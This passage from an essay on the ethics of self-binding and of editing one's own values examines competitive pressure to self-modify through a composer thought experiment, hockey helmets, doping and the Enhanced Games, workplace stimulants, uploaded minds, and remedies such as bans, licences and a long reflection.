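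Many patients like the idea of binding themselves. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey conducted through a British charity. Of the 932 respondents with the disorder, 77 per cent thought self-binding was a good idea. The researchers analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave. Among the 463 supporters, 89 per cent said illness distorted their thinking, while 40 per cent of the 65 opponents said their thinking when unwell was valid.

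These answers are better evidence than the gladness of the clinic's patients. Most of the 565 respondents had been in hospital for their mental health, a third had been detained there, and they had recovered enough to compare being ill with being well. Supporters were also more likely than opponents to have been detained (36 per cent against 25 per cent). Still, the response rate was under 6 per cent, and people who hated their treatment may have left the charity's mailing list. Few people fill in a long questionnaire while manic, so the survey mostly records what people think, when well, of how they are when ill.

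When a patient who signed a self-binding directive recovers, she can say that her doctors acted too soon and revoke it. The composer's directive would lack this check if her treatment is permanent, because she could review the arrangement with her old values only if someone restored them.

Even in psychiatry, self-binding directives are hardest to justify when they are most useful, because the patient may still have the capacity to decide. Scholten and colleagues say that it would be wrong to override a refusal from someone who still has that capacity. But patients want help at the first warning signs, when they may still be able to decide. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that people usually intend such contracts for moments when the patient is most likely still legally competent.

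### Overruling someone who is competent

Suppose the composer has told her friend to have the treatment reversed after a year, whatever she says by then. When the year ends, she refuses. She is calm and well informed, and can explain her old ambition better than most of her critics could. To go ahead, a doctor would have to restrain or trick her, and would then replace a competent adult's values against her will, as the dean did to Beth.

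She agreed to it a year ago, as her friend could point out, but a patient can normally withdraw consent until the procedure begins. Courts hold competent people to some old promises, but if a singer breaks a contract, a court will usually make her pay damages rather than force her to sing.

The friend could also argue that the composer's autonomy belongs to her whole life, and that she planned this part of it. Pettigrew considers whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to each of her successive selves. If it belongs to each self, people who bind their later selves take away some of those selves' autonomy, but if it belongs to the whole person, binding can be part of running one's own life. He doesn't choose between these views, and he raises a further problem for both. Many philosophers say that a person's preferences are autonomous if she would endorse them on reflection, but they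 don't say when she has to endorse them. If it's while she has them, the contented addict's preferences count as autonomous. If it's beforehand, many loving parents' preferences don't count, because they didn't want children until they had them.

Appealing to the composer's whole life can't settle the matter, because that life contains both the plan and the refusal. A rule that the earliest plan always takes priority would also be absurd. Pettigrew says that a similar rule about keeping to plans seems to make it irrational ever to form a new preference and act on it.

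A better answer is to arrange the treatment so that nobody has to force her. If it wears off after three months, the clinic only has to decline to renew it for a while. Wijsbek and Nys draw a similar line in medicine: doctors violate a patient's autonomy if they treat her against her will, but not if they refuse a request to end her life. The treated composer might object that if she needs the next dose to stay who she is, withholding it is rather like withholding insulin from a diabetic. That is a fair objection to a permanent refusal, but a much weaker one to a break of a few weeks that she agreed to and that ends with her free to start again. During the break, she can judge the past three months by her old values and decide, untreated, whether to resume. The treated composer could reasonably call that unfair, but somebody has to make the decision, and the untreated composer has at least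 lived both ways.

The composer has no such arrangement for a change that can't wear off. She can ask independent people to review her decision beforehand, as the law requires for some brain operations, but their review wouldn't let her undo the change. If the clinic offered to remove her ambition with a permanent edit and promised to restore it on request, she should consider how likely she would be to ask for it back. If she would never ask, the expected value is still −2.

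## Competition as a reason to self-modify

The composer has rivals, and they can go to clinics too. Suppose an opera house will commission one new work, and only she and one rival are in the running. A clinic offers each of them a permanent edit that would make composing the only thing they care about. Neither wants to stop caring about friends or sleep, but anyone who has the edit will work sixteen hours a day and probably beat a rival who hasn't. By their present values, they rate the possible results like this, with the composer's rating first:

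| | Rival refuses | Rival has the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Composer refuses | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| Composer has the edit | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

A woman and her rival are each deciding whether to edit their own preferences. If he refuses, she gets a payoff of 7 with the edit and 5 without it. If he has the edit, she gets 3 with it and 1 without it. She does better with the edit whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So they both have it and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

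Someone who judges every change by her present values, as Isaacs recommends, would normally refuse an edit like this. Here, by the same standard, she should accept it, because her rival's choice can make her life worse even if she doesn't modify herself.

### Hockey helmets

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), quotes a 1969 magazine report written just after a hockey stick injured a Boston player's brain. One player admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he didn't because the other players didn't. If the league forced everyone to wear one, he said, "nobody would mind". Another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that viewers in Boston could see that he hadn't.

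A column in the Taipei Times (2005) explains why hockey players chose not to wear helmets. A bareheaded player may see and hear a little better, which helps his team. But if everyone goes bareheaded, no team has an advantage and all the players are in more danger. In secret ballots, players almost always favoured a rule requiring helmets. The column concludes that the rules people support may reveal more about their values than their individual choices do. In 1979 the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players but let existing players go without. The last player without a helmet retired in 1997.

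### When nobody wants a repeal

A player who takes off his helmet still cares just as much about his head, so he can still vote for a rule requiring helmets. The composers' edit would change their preferences, and therefore how they vote. Afterwards each might rate a life of constant work at 9 and the old life at 2, and both would refuse if the clinic offered to reverse both edits at once.

In a larger profession, the votes would shift gradually. If a hundred composers all favour a ban on the edit, but each one who gives in and has it then opposes the ban, the ban loses once 51 have had the edit. A hundred players who favoured a helmet rule would still vote for it unanimously after they had all stopped wearing helmets, because playing without one doesn't change their preference.

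Once everybody is at 9, their approval of the edit doesn't show that the problem is solved, because they would approve just as strongly if it had ruined their lives by every standard they used to hold. Some edits wouldn't produce this approval. If an edit made composers care only about winning commissions, the losers would be miserable and might well vote for a ban. A clinic that wanted satisfied customers would make them love composing rather than winning.

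### Improving rank and improving lives

The commission is a positional good. *The Ethics of Genetic Enhancement* uses this term for goods whose value to a person depends on how much of them others have, such as height. The economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term in 1976, used it slightly differently. According to *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025), he meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. If there are three attractive jobs, the three best-qualified applicants get them, and there are still only three jobs if all the applicants study for two more years.

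*Enhancement and Equality* (Bognar 2012) describes competition among parents who could use gene therapy to have taller children. The first parents to use it give their children an advantage. Once most parents use it, the rest pay only so that their children won't be the short ones. Poorer families lose most, because they have better uses for the money.

Few enhancements affect only a person's rank relative to others. Resistance to disease benefits a person however healthy her neighbours are, and *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* mentions proposals to enhance judges, surgeons and pilots for the sake of the people who depend on them. Intelligence helps people compete for jobs, but the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that it also becomes more useful as more people have it, because they can do things together that a few clever people couldn't. Bognar accepts this but replies that the harm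 from competition could still outweigh the benefit.

The composers' table shows how much benefit would be enough. The edit is worth 2 to whoever has it and costs the other person 4. If it also gave the other person something worth g, perhaps better music to learn from, then:

Each composer's rating if both have the edit = 5 + 2 − 4 + g = 3 + g

That is more than 5 if g is more than 2.

Bognar also considers enhancements so harmful that people would avoid them if everyone else had them. Suppose pairs of people compete for an advantage worth 1, and the social costs are c if both are enhanced. When c is greater than 1, the share of people who enhance themselves settles at 1/c. If c is 4, a quarter of people enhance themselves and the rest give way. Bognar expects that quarter to be mostly people who are already rich or powerful, so the result would be inequality rather than an arms race.

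### Athletes, students and soldiers

No clinic offers the composers' edit, so the evidence about competitive pressure comes from changes to ability. In 2018 Rolf Ulrich and colleagues published a survey of athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics, designed so that no answer could incriminate the person who gave it. The researchers estimated that 44 per cent of the athletes had doped in the year before the survey, whereas drug tests usually catch 1 or 2 per cent.

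The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas in May 2026, removed the ban on performance-enhancing drugs. The organizers said that 38 of the 42 competitors had taken banned substances under medical supervision (Muller, 2026, *Enhanced Games*). Winners got $250,000, with a $1 million bonus for beating a world record. The Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* reports that a giant screen showed spectators that 90.5 per cent of the athletes had taken a form of testosterone and 61.9 per cent had taken stimulants.

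Bangor University (2026) points out that only one world record fell in 22 events, and that three athletes who said they were clean won theirs. The record-breaking swimmer also wore a suit that the Olympics ban. These results don't help to sell the drugs, but they are weak evidence of how well the drugs work, since the clean winners may have been the best athletes there. People can also end up in an arms race over something useless if they all believe it works. The company behind the Games sells many of the same substances to the public.

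Money attracted athletes too. Hunter Armstrong, one of the clean winners, said that eight swimmers from the US national team had asked him how to enter next time (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games, Getting Paid*). They may also intend to race clean, but they would be competing against people who don't.

In the 1980s the physician Bob Goldman reported that about half of the elite athletes he asked would take a drug that guaranteed a gold medal but killed them five years later. When James Connor and colleagues asked 212 athletes the same question in 2013, only two said yes, and thirteen said they would take the drug if it were legal. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a ban can influence people even when they imagine they won't be caught.

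The drugs used at work and at university are mostly stimulants. In the Global Drug Survey, the share of respondents who said they had used stimulants to improve mental performance in the past year rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 14 per cent in 2017. The respondents are volunteers who take more drugs than most people, so the rise is more informative than the percentages themselves. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers stimulants or a placebo, then asked them to choose the most valuable items that would fit in a knapsack. On stimulants, the volunteers spent longer on the task but made worse choices. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* describes evidence that improving one mental ability can impair another, such as a trade-off between long-term and working memory.

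A pill that makes people work longer without working better could still spread through an office where managers reward long hours. The economist George Akerlof observed that employees can improve their chances of promotion by staying late, but if everyone stays late, no one's chances improve. Kovvali and Masur (2025), in *Labor, Leisure, and Law*, write that Americans work harder than people in many other rich countries, and that legal scholars often treat the wish for leisure as a problem to solve.

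Armies have the strongest reason to keep up with their rivals. The US Air Force has approved modafinil for personnel who must fight without enough sleep, according to *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*. In 2020 France's defence ethics committee approved research on augmented soldiers, but ruled out changes that would weaken a soldier's free will or stop him from returning to civilian life. A joint study of human augmentation, published by the British and German defence ministries in 2021, suggested that countries might decide whether to use it based on national interest, whatever the ethical arguments.

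Some companies want to help people keep up with machines. Elon Musk has long said this is one purpose of Neuralink. By early 2026, the company had put brain implants in about 20 people, which let paralysed patients control computers. In January 2026 Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, raised about $250 million to "bridge" biological and artificial intelligence. Neither company sells anything that edits a person's values.

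### Minds without leisure

Competition could also change which values are common without anyone having their values edited. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines uploaded minds that can pay to copy themselves. He suggests that people may have evolved humour, music and dancing partly to show off their good qualities to mates and allies. If a trusted agency could certify those qualities, the display would be wasted effort, and minds that skipped it would make more copies. In a bleaker version, uploads replace one part of their minds after another with efficient standard modules, until they have a thriving economy in which nobody is conscious.

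A small advantage would be enough. Suppose one upload in a thousand never takes time off, and that uploads of this kind make 10 per cent more copies each month than the others:

Ratio of workaholics to the rest after 73 months = (1 ÷ 999) × 1.1⁷³ = 1.05

They would be the majority in about six years, although no upload had changed its mind about anything.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a similar economy, in which an employer trains one emulated worker and copies it a million times. Hanson expects these workers to reject many values that people now hold dear, but is more optimistic about their lives. Overcoming Bias' *Play Will Persist* explains why. Through play, people practise skills, discover new ways of doing things, learn to trust each other and establish status. Emulated workers would need to do all of this too, so they would probably play nearly as much as people have through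 most of history. Hanson does not extend this prediction to the distant future.

Hard work need not be unpleasant. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warns against assuming that emulated workers would be miserable just because the reader would be miserable in their place.

Hanson is probably right that useful play would survive for a while. But a chess game that sharpens a worker's mind is more likely to survive than an afternoon lying on the grass, and Bostrom's certifying agency could take over some of play's other uses. And play would be worth nothing to the workers if they had no experiences. The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib that Hanson tacitly assumes emulations are as human as anyone else. Caplan thinks an author neutral on this question would have spent about half the book on biological humans, instead of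 about 2 per cent.

Abundance might remove this competitive pressure. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* describes a scenario from Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* in which machines do all economically valuable work at almost no cost. It also cites John Maynard Keynes's prediction that within a century people would need to work only 15 hours a week, which hasn't quite come true. Keynes had allowed for one reason, that people's desire to be superior to others might be insatiable. Machines couldn't give everyone the best seat at a premiere, however much they produced. If minds can copy themselves, their numbers could also grow until there were few resources for each.

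In 2004, Bostrom proposed coordination by a "singleton" as a remedy. This is his term for a single authority at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government. It could tax minds that had given up everything but work and subsidize the others. In the example above, a tax of just over 9 per cent on the workaholics' resources would cancel their advantage. Hanson told The Not Unreasonable Podcast that he thinks competition is likely to stay strong. If he is right, such an authority may never exist. A singleton could also impose bad values, with no rival to stop it.

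### Bans, licences and agreed limits

Composers don't need a world government to help themselves, or even everybody's agreement. Suppose there are many of them, and a fraction f of each one's rivals have had the edit:

Rating if she refuses = 5 − 4f

Rating if she has the edit = 7 − 4f

A person always gets 2 more with the edit than without it. But as long as fewer than half of the profession have the edit, those who refuse get more than 3, which is what everyone would get if they all had it. A pact to refuse therefore benefits its members if it covers more than half of the profession, even though people outside it do better still. Schelling calls such a group a viable coalition.

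Each member could still gain 2 by cheating. If the composers caught every cheat, a penalty slightly greater than 2 would deter cheating. If they caught one in fifty, about as many as drug tests catch, the penalty would have to be more than 100. A referee can easily see that a hockey player isn't wearing a helmet, but a composer who has had the edit may look like someone who has always worked hard. It would be easier to inspect the few clinics able to perform the edit than all their possible customers.

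Peter Singer thinks a national ban on genetic enhancement would fail because patients could go abroad. Bognar agrees that it probably would, but replies that this doesn't make enhancement harmless. Even a partly effective ban would help the composers, because each reduction in f makes life better for those who refuse and those who don't.

Licensing would let regulators permit a drug that steadies the hands for surgeons but forbid it in piano competitions. Duke University drew a similar distinction between uses in 2011, when it began to treat unauthorized use of prescription drugs for academic work as cheating. For enhancements that improve health, Bognar would often prefer public provision to restriction, so that poor people benefit too. Public provision would be a mistake for the composers' edit, because giving it to all of them would only bring them to 3 sooner.

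A government can also make excess expensive without forbidding it. American law, for example, requires employers to pay extra for work beyond 40 hours a week. The column on Schelling defends this as a kind of helmet rule, because each worker might accept longer hours even though none gains once the others do the same.

Agreements between armies are harder to enforce, because a government that suspects its enemy of cheating has a reason to cheat first. The French limits don't depend on other countries' restraint. France may also give up little by keeping them, since soldiers who can't question an order or return to civilian life are a danger to their own side.

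Any of these rules has to come early when it applies to value editing. A league can require helmets after ten years of injuries, and the players may be relieved. If composers waited ten years to ban value editing, they might not find a majority for the ban and might have to force it on people who were happy with their edits.

### Waiting for a long reflection

Some philosophers would postpone such changes for much longer. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), propose a long reflection, a period, perhaps centuries long, in which humanity settles questions of value before taking irreversible steps. Most of life could go on as usual during this period, and Ord doesn't expect everyone to do philosophy.

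Value editing is a good thing to postpone because it could change the opinions of the people who are supposed to be reflecting on what to value. If workaholics became the majority during that time, even a fair and patient debate might conclude that leisure is worthless. Waiting also keeps options open, since people who edit themselves first may never reconsider.

But advertising, schooling, antidepressants and competition for jobs have already shaped what the people doing the reflecting want. Someone who grew up in a society that prizes long hours may find it obvious that ambition is good. A debate could never start if it needed participants whose values nobody had influenced. A more modest aim is to include people with different influences, such as monks as well as investment bankers, and to stop any of them from editing the others' values. The participants would also have to decide whether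 to include people whose values had already been edited. Excluding them would silence the only people who know what the edit is like, but counting their votes would give every clinic a reason to treat as many people as possible before the debate began.

A long reflection would also need somebody to enforce it, and Hanson objected in 2021 that this would require a powerful world government. That government would be in the position of Bostrom's singleton, and it might find reasons never to end the debate.

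Meanwhile, people who would benefit from an edit would have to go without it. If 1 per cent of eight billion people have a craving or a cruel streak that they sincerely want to lose, a delay of fifty years would mean they live with it for up to four billion more years in total. If the reflection lasted for centuries, none of them would live to see it end. An unwilling addict could reasonably object that people don't need to settle the meaning of life before removing his desire for heroin.

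Regulators could make an exception for him, as sports authorities do for athletes who need a banned drug to treat an illness. The exception would be easiest to justify when an edit gives nobody a competitive advantage and the person has wanted it for years. The composers' edit meets neither condition. But people would constantly try to qualify for the exception when they shouldn't. For example, a composer who wanted the commission badly enough could tell a doctor that her love of sleep was a disorder.
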